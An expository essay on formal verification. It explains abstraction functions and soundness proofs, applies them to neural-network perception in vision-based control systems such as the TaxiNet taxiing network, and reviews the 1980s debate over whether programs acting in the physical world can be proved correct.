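# Neural network perception as an abstraction function that cannot be proved sound

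## Abstraction functions and what a soundness proof gives

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification. Unlike a test, which covers a single run of the system, a proof covers every run. Engineers have applied the method to processor circuits, communication protocols and control software. Large systems are hard to verify because each extra bit of memory can double the number of possible states, and a program that checks them all soon runs out of time. Verifiers therefore work on a simplified description that keeps only the details relevant to the property they want to prove. A separate soundness proof shows that if the property holds for the description, it also holds for the system.

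The control software in autonomous cars and aircraft acts on short descriptions of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "two metres left of the centre line". In many designs, a neural network computes these descriptions from camera images. The network then plays the role of the abstraction function in a verification proof, because it maps a detailed state to a simple description. This complicates the proof because the detailed state is a piece of the physical world, which has no formal definition. In the ordinary case, the system and its description are both mathematical objects.

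### The signs of integers

The usual teaching example replaces integers with their signs. A concrete state is a state in full detail, here an integer such as 7 or −12. An abstract state is a simplified description that may fit many concrete states at once. Four descriptions are enough for the example: negative, zero, positive and unknown. (A fifth, "none", stands for the empty set and matters only for the bookkeeping.)

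Two maps connect the levels. The abstraction function, written α, takes a set of concrete states to the most precise description that fits all of them. So α({7}) is positive and α({2, 9}) is positive, while α({−5, 2}) is unknown. So is α({0, 2}), because the list has no entry for "zero or positive". The concretization function, written γ, runs the other way, from a description to the set of all concrete states of which it is true:

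- γ(negative) = {…, −3, −2, −1}
- γ(zero) = {0}
- γ(positive) = {1, 2, 3, …}
- γ(unknown) = all integers

γ works as a dictionary. It fixes what a person who asserts "positive" has committed to.

Applying α and then γ loses information. For example, α maps {2, 9} to "positive", and γ maps "positive" to the set of all positive integers, which contains 2 and 9 along with infinitely many other numbers. The extra numbers do not make verification unsound, but losing 9 would, because a conclusion about the smaller set would not cover something the system really does.

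Patrick and Radhia Cousot, two French computer scientists, built a general theory on this idea in 1977 and named it abstract interpretation. They tied the two maps together with a condition from order theory, the Galois connection. Write z ⊑ z′ when description z is at least as precise as z′, so that positive ⊑ unknown. Then for every set S of concrete states and every description z,

α(S) ⊑ z if and only if S ⊆ γ(z).

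A description z covers every state in S exactly when α(S) is at least as precise as z. Since α(S) is at least as precise as itself, S ⊆ γ(α(S)), so abstraction never drops an actual state. Any other description that covers S is no more precise than α(S), so α always picks the most precise one available.

A best description does not always exist. Suppose the concrete object is a round disc and the permitted descriptions are polygons that enclose it. Cutting across a corner of any such polygon gives a tighter one, so no polygon is the tightest. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, points out that the theory has alternative versions for such cases. These versions keep γ and require that the actual state x lie in γ(z) for whatever description z the analysis produces. Soundness needs only this requirement, which is also the only part of the theory that might apply to a perception network,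 since there is no guarantee that the network's output is the best description available.

### A sound rule, an unsound rule and a false proof

An analysis that works on signs needs rules for computing with them. For addition they are as follows.

| + | negative | zero | positive | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **negative** | negative | negative | unknown | unknown |
| **zero** | negative | zero | positive | unknown |
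| **positive** | unknown | positive | positive | unknown |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Write ⊕ for this addition on signs. It is sound if, for all descriptions z₁ and z₂,

x₁ ∈ γ(z₁) and x₂ ∈ γ(z₂) together imply x₁ + x₂ ∈ γ(z₁ ⊕ z₂).

For any two numbers that fit the two descriptions, the sum must fit the description in the table. The entry for positive plus negative, "unknown", meets this requirement. It is the only entry that does, because the sum can be positive (5 + (−2) = 3), zero (2 + (−2) = 0), or negative (2 + (−5) = −3).

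These entries can be calculated by applying γ to both descriptions, adding each number in one set to each number in the other, and applying α to the set of results. For positive and negative, the sums include every integer, and α maps the set of all integers to "unknown". Cousot's *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* sets out to derive the rule of signs this way, by calculation from the formal meaning of arithmetic expressions. Such a table is sound by construction and as precise as the four descriptions allow.

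If the table entry for positive plus negative is changed to positive, the analysis can report a false property as proved. For example, a program sets a balance to 2 and a charge to −5, then stores their sum as the total, and the programmer wants a proof that the total is always above zero. The analysis classifies 2 as positive and −5 as negative, looks up the altered entry, and gets "positive". Every member of γ(positive) is above zero, so the analysis reports the property as proved, even though the total is −3. Each inference after the table lookup is valid, so a reader who checked only those inferences would find no error.

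The altered rule gives the correct sign for infinitely many pairs, including 5 + (−2) and 100 + (−1). A tester who tried only sums in which the positive number had the larger absolute value would find no errors. Soundness is a claim about all pairs, so no number of successful tests can establish it, and the single pair 2 and −5 refutes it.

The same definition applies to any operation. If f acts on concrete states and f♯ is its counterpart on descriptions, then f♯ is sound when x ∈ γ(z) implies f(x) ∈ γ(f♯(z)). Composing sound operations gives another sound operation. If f♯ and g♯ are both sound and x ∈ γ(z), then f(x) ∈ γ(f♯(z)), so g(f(x)) ∈ γ(g♯(f♯(z))). The designer of an analysis can therefore prove soundness once for each kind of instruction in a programming language, and it will hold for every program in that language.

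Imprecision also builds up as steps are combined. Let x be positive and compute x + (−x). The sign of −x is negative, and the table gives "unknown" for the sum, although the sum is always zero. Each step was as precise as possible on its own, but the analysis kept only signs, so it lost the link between the two numbers. A programmer checking whether the result could be negative would get a warning about something that cannot happen.

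Such a warning is a false alarm, and a sound analysis may produce any number of them. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation*, gives the example of a shopping bill. Four items priced at $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85 total $75.60. Rounding each price up to the next ten dollars gives an estimate of $90. A shopper with $100 can safely go to the till, while one with $80 gets a false alarm despite having enough money. Rounding to the *nearest* ten dollars would give $70, which is closer to the true total but would send a shopper with $72 to the till without enough money. Rounding up is less accurate here, but it is sound because an over-approximation never falls below the true total, a guarantee that closeness on average doesn't provide.

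In Cousot's terms, an abstraction is sound if every conclusion drawn from it is true of the concrete system. An unsound method, such as debugging, can pass a faulty program because it leaves out some executions. An abstraction is complete if it can be used to prove every relevant truth about the concrete system, and an incomplete method can raise an alarm over a correct program. Because the interesting properties of programs are undecidable, every automatic tool must fail to finish, miss errors or raise false alarms on some programs. Designers of sound analysers that always finish therefore accept some false alarms.

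### From single steps to every run

Signs describe one moment in a computation, but safety usually depends on what happens over time. For example, a train controller must never reach a state in which two trains hold the same stretch of track. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) shows how abstraction applies to such claims. It describes a program as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a relation that lists which states can follow which. Model checking, the method it builds on, automatically searches such a system for violations of a property.

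Their abstraction assigns one description to each concrete state. It plays the part of α, so α(x) can stand here for the description of a single state x. A smaller transition system, whose states are the descriptions, counts as an abstract model of the original when it meets two conditions:

1. If x is an initial state of the system, then α(x) is an initial state of the model.
2. If the system can go from x to x′, then the model can go from α(x) to α(x′).

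The two conditions require the model to have a counterpart for everything the system does, but allow it to have other behaviour as well. Such a model is called an over-approximation. The tightest one contains only what the two conditions require, but it often takes too much computation to build exactly. Clarke and colleagues therefore build a looser model directly from the program text, and prove that doing so can add transitions but never remove any.

 

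A safety property proved for the model now carries over to the real system by a short argument. Suppose the verifier has shown that no run of the model reaches an unsafe description, where a description counts as unsafe if even one concrete state that fits it is unsafe. Suppose also, for contradiction, that the real system has a run x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that ends in an unsafe state. Then α(x₀) is an initial state of the model by the first condition, and the model can take each step from α(xᵢ) to α(xᵢ₊₁) by the second. So α(x₀), …, α(xₙ) is a run of the model that ends in an unsafe description, which the verifier has ruled out. Hence the system has no such run. If the model lacked even one transition that the system can make, the argument would fail at that step, and the proof would give no assurance about any run that includes that transition.

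Clarke and colleagues prove this for the class of properties that make a claim about all runs. Claims that some run exists do not transfer, because the abstraction may have added that run. Absence of deadlock can also fail to transfer, because the abstraction may add a transition out of a state in which the real system is stuck.

Abstraction can greatly reduce the work of verification. One of their examples is a pipelined arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. Another is a multiplier for 16-bit numbers. They replaced numbers by their remainders on division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, and checked that the output had the remainder a correct product would have in each case. No two of these divisors share a common factor, and their product is 110,880, which exceeds the 65,536 values that 16 bits can hold. The five remainders therefore determine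 the output exactly, and the checks together prove it correct. The verification took just under half an hour on a workstation of the time, whereas direct verification was not feasible.

The soundness proof carried over only what that specification stated, and the paper points out that a multiplier that always signalled overflow would have satisfied it. A second abstraction, which kept only the number of bits in each input, ruled this out by showing that the circuit never signals overflow when the two lengths add up to 16 or less and always does when they add up to 18 or more. When they add up to 17, this abstraction can't determine whether the circuit should signal overflow, because the product may or may not fit.

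### Spurious counterexamples

When an abstract model fails a check, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the property. The real system may have no such run, in which case the counterexample is spurious. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues give the example of a traffic light in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. The light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the property is that it always turns red again. An abstraction merges green and yellow into one description, "go". Because green can lead to yellow, the model has a step from "go" to "go", which it can repeat without limit. The checker therefore returns a run that starts at red and then stays in "go" for ever. The real light has no such run, because yellow always leads to red.

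Their remedy is a loop in which the tool tests whether the abstract run corresponds to a run of the concrete system. If it does, the error is real and the tool reports it. If not, the tool finds the shortest opening stretch of the run that has no concrete counterpart, splits the last description in that stretch into finer ones, and checks the new model. For the traffic light, splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the false run. The tool made three such refinements on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches and found a subtle error. Two existing model checkers had been unable to handle the design.

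Each pass through the loop depends on a comparison with the concrete system, which the tool can make only because it has a formal representation of that system and can compute its transitions. Without such a representation, an engineer who received an abstract counterexample would have no mechanical way to tell a real fault from an artefact of the abstraction.

### What the proof needs before it starts

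Soundness relates a program's semantics to an abstraction of it, and a proof needs a mathematical definition of each. Cousot (2000) describes the 1977 method as first defining the program's executions formally and then approximating them. Møller, in *Static Program Analysis*, likewise says that asking whether an analysis is sound requires a precise definition of the programming language's semantics and precise definitions of the abstractions in terms of it.

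Whether a rule is sound depends on how the concrete operations are defined. "Positive plus positive is positive" is sound for mathematical integers but unsound for Java's standard 32-bit integers, where 2,147,483,647 + 1 gives −2,147,483,648. The designer of the analysis can easily correct the rule, because Java's specification states what addition does at the limit. Cousot's 2008 overview similarly notes that model checking may be sound with respect to the model but unsound with respect to the system that the model represents. A soundness theorem applies to the concrete behavior as someone defined it, so a machine that behaves differently can fail even though the theorem remains true.

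γ has to be fixed in advance as well. Suppose an analyst whose rule has labelled −3 "positive" could reply that "positive" had only ever meant "some integer". No rule would then be unsound, and no proof would tell anyone anything about the total. For signs, γ takes four lines to write. For "pedestrian ahead", somebody would have to specify which arrangements of a street the phrase is true of, before the camera takes its first image.

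## What soundness would mean for a network that reads images

A vehicle that steers by camera goes through the same cycle over and over. Write x for the state of the world (where the vehicle is, which way it points, what stands near it) and e for conditions that change the image without changing x, such as light and weather. The camera produces an image c(x, e), and the network h computes a short description from it, z = h(c(x, e)). A controller g then computes an action from z alone. The action changes the state, and the camera takes its next image from there. If f stands for the dynamics, the rules by which a state and an action determine the next state, one turn of the cycle is

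x′ = f(x, g(h(c(x, e)))).

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a lane-keeping car in these terms. Its f is a few lines of geometry, and its g is a short formula for the steering angle. The camera and the network together form the perception map from x and e to z. This map plays the role that α had in the signs example.

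### TaxiNet

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for keeping an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the line.

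Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed a 24-layer version in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. It takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, so it reduces 216,000 numbers to two. Their safety limits were looser than Boeing's 1.5 m. The aircraft had to stay within 8 m of the centre line, beyond which it would leave the taxiway, and within 35° of the line's direction. They rounded the two outputs to five positions and three headings, which gives fifteen possible descriptions.

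Here x consists of the distance p and the heading θ, and everything else that affects the image, including lighting, belongs to e. The effect of e can be large. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet gave the right heading class for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a control formula for the same taxiing task, with a Cessna 208B rolling at 5 m/s. The steering angle is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is in metres and the angles are in degrees. If the network's estimates are right, an aircraft 2 m off the line and parallel to it steers 1.48° back towards the line.

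### The definition

Suppose an engineer has fixed, for every description z, the set γ(z) of world states of which z is true. Perception is sound if

x ∈ γ(h(c(x, e))) for every state x and all conditions e in scope.

The scope is the range of states and conditions that the claim covers, for example dry taxiways in daylight.

For TaxiNet, γ must allow some error, since no camera measures distance exactly. Păsăreanu and colleagues count an output as misbehaviour if it is off by more than 1 m or more than 5°. With that tolerance, the output "2 m left, heading 0°" is true of every state in which the aircraft is between 1 and 3 m left of the line and points within 5° of its direction. Soundness would mean that no image in scope leads to a larger error.

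The definition compares z with the world without specifying what an image must look like, which would be difficult. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that a "lane" is hard to specify in terms of pixel intensities, whereas the requirement that a car stay in its lane is easy to state. An engineer who writes γ as a set of positions does not have to list the pixel patterns that count as a lane.

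Soundness in this sense is what a safety proof for the whole cycle needs. Let I be a set of states, all of them safe, and suppose the engineer has proved the following condition on the controller:

for every x in I and every z with x ∈ γ(z), the next state f(x, g(z)) is also in I.

This is ordinary mathematics about f, g and γ and does not involve the camera. If perception is sound, the actual z always satisfies x ∈ γ(z), so an aircraft that starts in I is still in I after every step. The argument no longer applies from the first unsound output onward, because the condition on the controller covers only descriptions that are true of x. Soundness holds for each combination of x and e separately, so the light can change between images without affecting the proof.

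LaValle, a roboticist, offers a second way to write the definition. In *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* (LaValle, 2009), he describes a sensor by its preimages, where the preimage of an output is the set of all states that could have produced it. For the perception map, let P(z) be the set of states x for which h(c(x, e)) = z under some e in scope. Soundness then says that

P(z) ⊆ γ(z) for every z.

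P(z) is a fact about the camera, the network and the world. γ(z) is a decision that somebody wrote down.

This form shows why soundness is hard to achieve when descriptions have sharp edges. If "centre" means less than 2 m from the line and "left" means 2 m or more to the left of it, a sound network has to distinguish an aircraft at 1.99 m from one at 2.01 m in every image. In LaValle's account, the preimages of an error-free sensor divide the states into sets that do not overlap. If the sensor can be off by up to ε, the preimage of a reading y is the interval from y − ε to y + ε, and the intervals for nearby readings overlap. The γ sets of neighbouring descriptions must also overlap, or soundness fails at every edge.

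### An abstraction that runs on board

In program analysis, the program being analyzed never uses α. The faulty sign table led to a false proof, but it did not change the program's total of −3. The perception map, however, is part of the running system. A wrong description from TaxiNet changes the steering, which changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next image the camera takes.

Repairs are harder for the same reason. The refinement tool of Clarke and colleagues could split a description in two without changing the circuit under test. But an engineer has to retrain a network to get a finer or more accurate description from it, which produces a different system with different errors.

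In the Cousots' theory, α and γ fit each other by definition, but a perception network's two maps also come from different places. The network is trained on labelled images, which makes its errors small on average over those images. Its γ comes from the controller's proof, because the engineer has to assume some accuracy to prove the condition on the controller, and that assumption determines what each output must mean. Training doesn't guarantee that P(z) lies inside γ(z). If an error turns up, the engineer can't simply enlarge γ(z), because the controller's proof may fail for the larger set.

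### Three things called abstraction

Researchers use "abstraction" to mean the perception map, a simplified model of that map, or a calculation inside the network. Each has its own soundness claim, and proving one does not prove the others.

The perception map is an abstraction in the sense defined above, since it takes a state of the world to a short description.

When the real perception map is too complicated to analyse, verification uses a simplified model instead. Hsieh, Li and colleagues use a function M that gives a set of possible outputs for each state, and they call M an abstraction if h(c(x, e)) always lies in M(x). In that case, the system with M in place of the camera and network over-approximates the real one, so a safety proof carries over. If M(x) consists of all descriptions z with x ∈ γ(z), this condition is the same as perceptual soundness, because the output lies in M(x)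 exactly when x lies in γ of the output. Păsăreanu and colleagues also replace the camera and network with a model, which they write as α, but their model gives a probability for each output instead of a set of possible outputs.

The calculation inside the network is abstract interpretation applied to the network's own arithmetic. An analyst takes a set of images, such as all those that differ from a given photograph by a small change in brightness, and describes it by an interval for each pixel. The analysis then computes intervals for each layer in turn. Take a single unit that outputs max(0, 2a − b), where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. If S is the set of images and h♯ is the interval version of the network, the soundness condition, which *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) states in nearly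 this form, is

h(S) ⊆ γ(h♯(α(S))).

Analysts can prove this because a trained network is a formula with known numbers in it. But here γ maps intervals to sets of network outputs, so the proof doesn't involve the state of the world. Suppose an analysis proves that TaxiNet's distance estimate stays between 1.9 and 2.3 m for every image close to a certain photograph. If the aircraft was actually 5 m from the line on the same side when the camera took that photograph, the theorem is still correct, but all of those estimates are wrong by at least 2.7 m.

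*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a small learned model that generates an image for each state, then computes sound bounds on what the controller network does with those images. These bounds are proved for the learned model, and the paper states that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

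### Unproved, unprovable and false

Many claims of soundness about the inside of large networks can be written as formulas but have not yet been proved. Watson and colleagues note that verification tools only work on networks of modest size. Better tools might settle these claims.

A claim is unprovable here if one of its terms has no mathematical definition from which a proof could start, though the claim may still be true. Hsieh, Li and colleagues take this view of the camera. They conclude that it "does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about the sensor in a real system, because the engineers may not know every condition that affects an image and do not know exactly how each one affects it.

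The soundness claim is false if the network's output is not true of the state for even one state and one set of conditions in scope. A single photograph can provide such a counterexample without a definition of the camera, as long as there is a trustworthy record of where the aircraft was.

TaxiNet is not sound with a tolerance of 1 m and 5°. Păsăreanu and colleagues report average errors of 1.185 m and 7.86° on their test images, so some individual errors must exceed the tolerance. Limiting the scope to bright images doesn't make the rounded version sound, since Watson and colleagues found that it gives the wrong heading class for almost 9% of them. Some of these errors may be near misses at the edge of a class, but they are still counterexamples if the classes have sharp edges.

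The same goes for any classifier with even one confirmed error in scope. No further proof effort can make it sound for that γ, so the useful work is to find a weaker claim that the evidence supports and the controller's proof can use. An engineer can allow larger errors, narrow the scope, or accept that the claim sometimes fails and limit how often. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, take the last approach. They write the network's output as the true quantity plus an unknown error. A conventional safety proof needs a bound on that error at every step, ideally a worst-case bound, and they observe that getting such a bound may require strong assumptions. They aim instead for a set that contains the system's states with a chosen level of confidence.

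LaValle uses a simple detector to show what a purely set-based reading leaves out. The detector indicates whether something is in a certain region, and it can produce false alarms and misses. If either error is possible in any state, then the preimages of "yes" and "no" are both the set of all states. By this standard the detector is "absolutely worthless", as he puts it, even if it errs once in a million readings. He adds that such a detector may be useful in practice, but showing this takes a probabilistic model of how often it errs.

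### A pedestrian behind a lorry

Some failures of soundness can occur however good the network is. Suppose a car approaches a parked lorry. In state x₁, a pedestrian is standing behind the lorry, completely hidden from the camera, with no visible shadow or reflection. State x₂ is the same street without her. If the conditions e are the same in both states, the two images are identical, c(x₁, e) = c(x₂, e), so the network computes the same output from both.

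Suppose the network has only two outputs, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and each refers to the whole street. The network must give the same answer in x₁, where there is a pedestrian, and in x₂, where there is none, so it is wrong in one of them, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. Earlier images do not help if the pedestrian was already behind the lorry when it came into view. Păsăreanu and colleagues set this problem aside for TaxiNet by assuming, in a footnote, that the relevant part of the state can be recovered from the image.

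Changing γ removes the contradiction. The description "no visible pedestrian" is true of both x₁ and x₂, so a network can output it soundly, but it rules out less than "no pedestrian" does. A proof that could assume "no pedestrian" might allow the car to pass the lorry at full speed. With the weaker description, the proof has to cover the case in which somebody steps out, which means a lower speed or a wider berth. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² and must be able to stop within 5 m can travel at no more than 32 km/h, even if it reacts instantly.

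The output can also be a set of possibilities. If a network returns {pedestrian, no pedestrian} for the area behind the lorry, the output means only that one of the two is true, and γ of the set is the union of the two γ sets. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a planner for self-driving cars that works this way. Wherever the edge of the visible area crosses a lane from which traffic could reach the car's path, the planner assumes a hidden vehicle, which may be anywhere along the edge and have any direction and speed within stated ranges. The planner computes a region that contains everywhere the vehicle could reach, and the car follows its intended path only while the planner can prove that a safe way out remains.

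The ranges behind this guarantee leave out hidden vehicles that are speeding excessively, on the grounds that the automated car would not be to blame for the collision. The guarantee also depends on the car detecting visible obstacles and correctly identifying which areas are hidden. If a network does this, a pedestrian in plain view whom it fails to detect is still a counterexample.

A robot can also respond to an "unknown" output by looking again. The system in *CLOSER* (2026), which searches for a named object, answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and after "uncertain" the robot moves to get another view. In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), a robot that cannot confirm that its next move is clear scans again, up to 32 times from the same spot. If it still cannot confirm the move, it stops. Both systems take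 longer when they withhold an answer.

### How large γ can be

The two halves of the proof pull γ in opposite directions. Let W(z) be the set of states from which the action g(z) leads to a state in I. The condition on the controller says that the part of γ(z) inside I must lie within W(z). Together with soundness this gives, for states in I,

P(z) ⊆ γ(z) ⊆ W(z).

A larger γ(z) makes the left-hand inclusion easier to satisfy and the right-hand one harder. In the lorry example, P(z) contains the state with the hidden pedestrian, whatever z is called. If g(z) is "continue at full speed", that state is outside W(z), so no choice of γ can satisfy both inclusions. If g(z) is "slow down", W(z) is larger and some choice of γ may satisfy both.

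At the extreme, a network could always output "anything is possible", for which γ is the set of all states. Such a network is sound whatever image it receives. LaValle orders sensors by how finely they distinguish states, and puts a dummy sensor of this kind at the bottom. Hsieh, Li and colleagues similarly note that an M that allows every output in every state is easy to understand but useless for proving safety. The controller would need one action that is safe in every state in I, and no such action exists for an aircraft that must correct to the left in some of those states and to the right in others.

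For cases between the extremes, we can quantify the trade-off using the taxiing controller. Suppose the distance estimate may be off by up to *a* metres and the heading estimate by up to *b* degrees. If both errors stay at their limits and push the aircraft in the same direction, the controller stops correcting when 0.74(*p* − *a*) − 0.44*b* = 0, where *p* is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres. The aircraft then settles at *p* = *a* + 0.59*b*.

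| Allowed error in distance | Allowed error in heading | Where the aircraft can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.5° | 2.0 m from the line |
| 1 m | 5° | 4.0 m from the line |
| 2 m | 10° | 7.9 m from the line |

None of these tolerances is tight enough to prove Boeing's 1.5 m requirement. TaxiNet's average errors rule out the first two as sound descriptions of its output. The third is compatible with those averages, but TaxiNet's largest errors may well exceed it. That tolerance would also let the aircraft settle about five centimetres inside the 8 m limit.

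## Why this soundness cannot be proved, and whether ordinary sensors differ

TaxiNet's measured errors already refute any tight soundness claim for it. Suppose that a better network stayed within its tolerance on every test image, and that its engineers wanted to prove it always would. The argument that they cannot has three premises:

1. A proof relates objects that somebody has formally defined.
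2. Nobody has formally defined the physical situations that a camera may meet, or how its images depend on them.
3. Nobody knows how to define a predicate such as "the road bends sharply to the right" in terms of pixels.

In the soundness claim x ∈ γ(h(c(x, e))), h and γ are formally defined. The camera c and the conditions e are physical and have no formal definition, so the claim cannot be proved.

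### Proofs about descriptions

In the late 1980s Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, verified parts of Viper, a microprocessor that British defence researchers had designed for uses such as nuclear plant control. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn writes that logical reasoning applies neither to an actual device nor to an intention. Engineers can observe and measure a chip, and they can prove things about a formal description of it, but they cannot prove that the description is accurate.

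Cohn's examples come from Viper, where both the top-level specification and the more detailed model below it contained errors. The designers had not intended these errors, and none appeared in the manufactured chips. Cohn herself swapped two line names while translating a block diagram into logic. She deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty version and found the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

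Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, describes a program specified to take a number C and return numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless to someone who wanted 2 and 7. A proof of correctness shows that a program and a specification agree, and Smith proposed calling this "relative consistency". In his picture, a model stands between the computer and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs correspond to models, but he knew of no theory of how models correspond to the world.

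All this is true of every physical system, so if it ruled out verifying a perception network, it would also rule out verifying a greenhouse heater.

### The missing definition of the camera

In 2021, Hsieh and colleagues gave several reasons for not proving anything about the camera. They noted that the conditions and their effects are unknown, and that real conditions may change during a run, whereas their model holds them fixed.

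Any proof that perception is sound needs at least one premise about the camera, c. Suppose the network outputs z for some image p, and some state x in scope lies outside γ(z). If the camera produces p in state x, the output is false and perception is unsound. Facts about the network cannot rule this out, because they concern only what happens after the camera has produced p. Every theorem about h, γ and the controller would still be true with such a camera, so soundness does not follow from those theorems.

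For TaxiNet, an engineer would have to show, for example, that the network never outputs 2 m for an image taken 5 m from the centre line, in any lighting within scope. Geometry determines where the centre line appears in the image if the paint is fresh and the lens is clean. Worn paint, tyre marks and a raindrop on the lens each require a further assumption, and nobody has a complete list of the assumptions needed.

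The one exception is a network whose outputs rule out no state in scope, like the one that always outputs "anything is possible".

If somebody defined c and the conditions in scope, soundness would become an ordinary mathematical statement that verifiers could try to prove or refute. Some researchers write formal models of a camera and a simple scene for this purpose, and their proofs hold for the modelled camera. Part of the obstacle is therefore the lack of a specification. But even with one, it is impossible in principle to prove soundness for the real camera without relying on observations of it.

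Hsieh and colleagues expressed both views in 2022. They dismissed proofs about the sensor and described a formal link between real perception and their simplified model as "well beyond available verification techniques". That wording allows for better techniques, but these would not show how a raindrop on the lens changes the image.

### Roads and pixels

An engineer might try to leave out the camera by writing a requirement about images, which concerns h alone. For example, the network must never suggest steering sharply to the left for any image in which the road bends sharply to the right.

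Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined requirements of this kind for an Audi network that computes the next waypoint for a car. They found it "practically impossible to characterize" the relevant images as constraints on pixel values. When they let every pixel take any value, verification always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts rejected as too unlike anything a car would meet. Cheng and colleagues then used a second network, trained on labelled examples, to recognise the bends.

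Their finding does not rule out a definition. A TaxiNet image consists of 216,000 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images is finite, at about 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰⁰. A list of all those that show a sharp right-hand bend would be a definition, although nobody could write it or check it. Even that list might not be enough to establish whether the road itself bends, because a camera could produce the same pixels from a real bend and from a large poster of one.

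Another problem is showing that a proposed definition is the right one. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened an attack on program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: if someone offers a precise definition to replace a vague intuitive idea, how do they intend to show that the two are the same?

The premise about pixels matters less for TaxiNet than for a pedestrian detector. TaxiNet's γ is defined without reference to pixels, while a pedestrian detector's γ is hard to write down even as a set of street scenes.

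### The program-verification debate

Engineers already rely on verified processors and operating systems, although nobody has proved that any of these matches its physical machine. If such a proof is impossible for every system, then the lack of one is not an objection specific to neural networks. Computer scientists and philosophers argued in the 1980s about whether such a proof is possible for any system.

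Smith's opening example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith saw no reason to expect that a correctness proof for the software would have revealed the problem, because the program did what the designers' model required and that model did not include the moon.

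The philosopher Fetzer (1988) went further than Smith. In *Program Verification*, he argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which cause events in a physical machine. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists (1989) complained that Fetzer had attacked a parody, because verifiers did not claim to guarantee absolutely how a program would run on hardware. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had claimed this. Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" could, in principle, be deduced from its text. When a mathematician later raised the importance of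 those four words, the logician Jon Barwise answered that "environment" is ambiguous. It can mean a running program's physical surroundings or an abstract mathematical object, and Hoare's claim is defensible only in the second sense.

Barwise summarises several calmer replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier and two co-authors conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the difference too small to matter. They regarded verification as a physical science whose purpose is accurate prediction. Dobson and Randell took a proof to be evidence that a program will run correctly, a hypothesis that experience can refute but never prove. Ladkin (2019) argues in *Fetzer* that some programs can be verified, because any program provably meets a specification that is logically equivalent to TRUE. The network that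 always outputs "anything is possible" can be proved sound for the same reason.

Much of the quarrel was about wording. Fetzer insisted in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against him, later wrote in a column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted by egdaylight on a blog about the history of computing).

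Barwise, too, had described verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and there is usually no way to prove the fit, though there can be good evidence for it. He thought this evidence was unusually strong for computers, because engineers build them and understand how they work. He was much less confident about models of a computer's surroundings, which he wrote are far harder to model than the computer or the solar system.

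McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, makes a similar distinction using a program that controls airport landings. One kind of specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, and whether the program meets it is a mathematical question. Another kind requires that the aeroplanes land safely. To prove that, a verifier has to assume that the pilots obey, that the radio works and that the sensors correctly detect where the aeroplanes are. The assumption about the sensors is a soundness claim about perception, and verifiers have always relied on it when verifying programs that act on the world.

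Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, told him that its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the timing, and whether the interface is the one they intended. Paulson adds that, on the evidence so far, people don't find bugs in verified code. Testers of the verified C compiler CompCert, for example, found bugs in its unverified parts.

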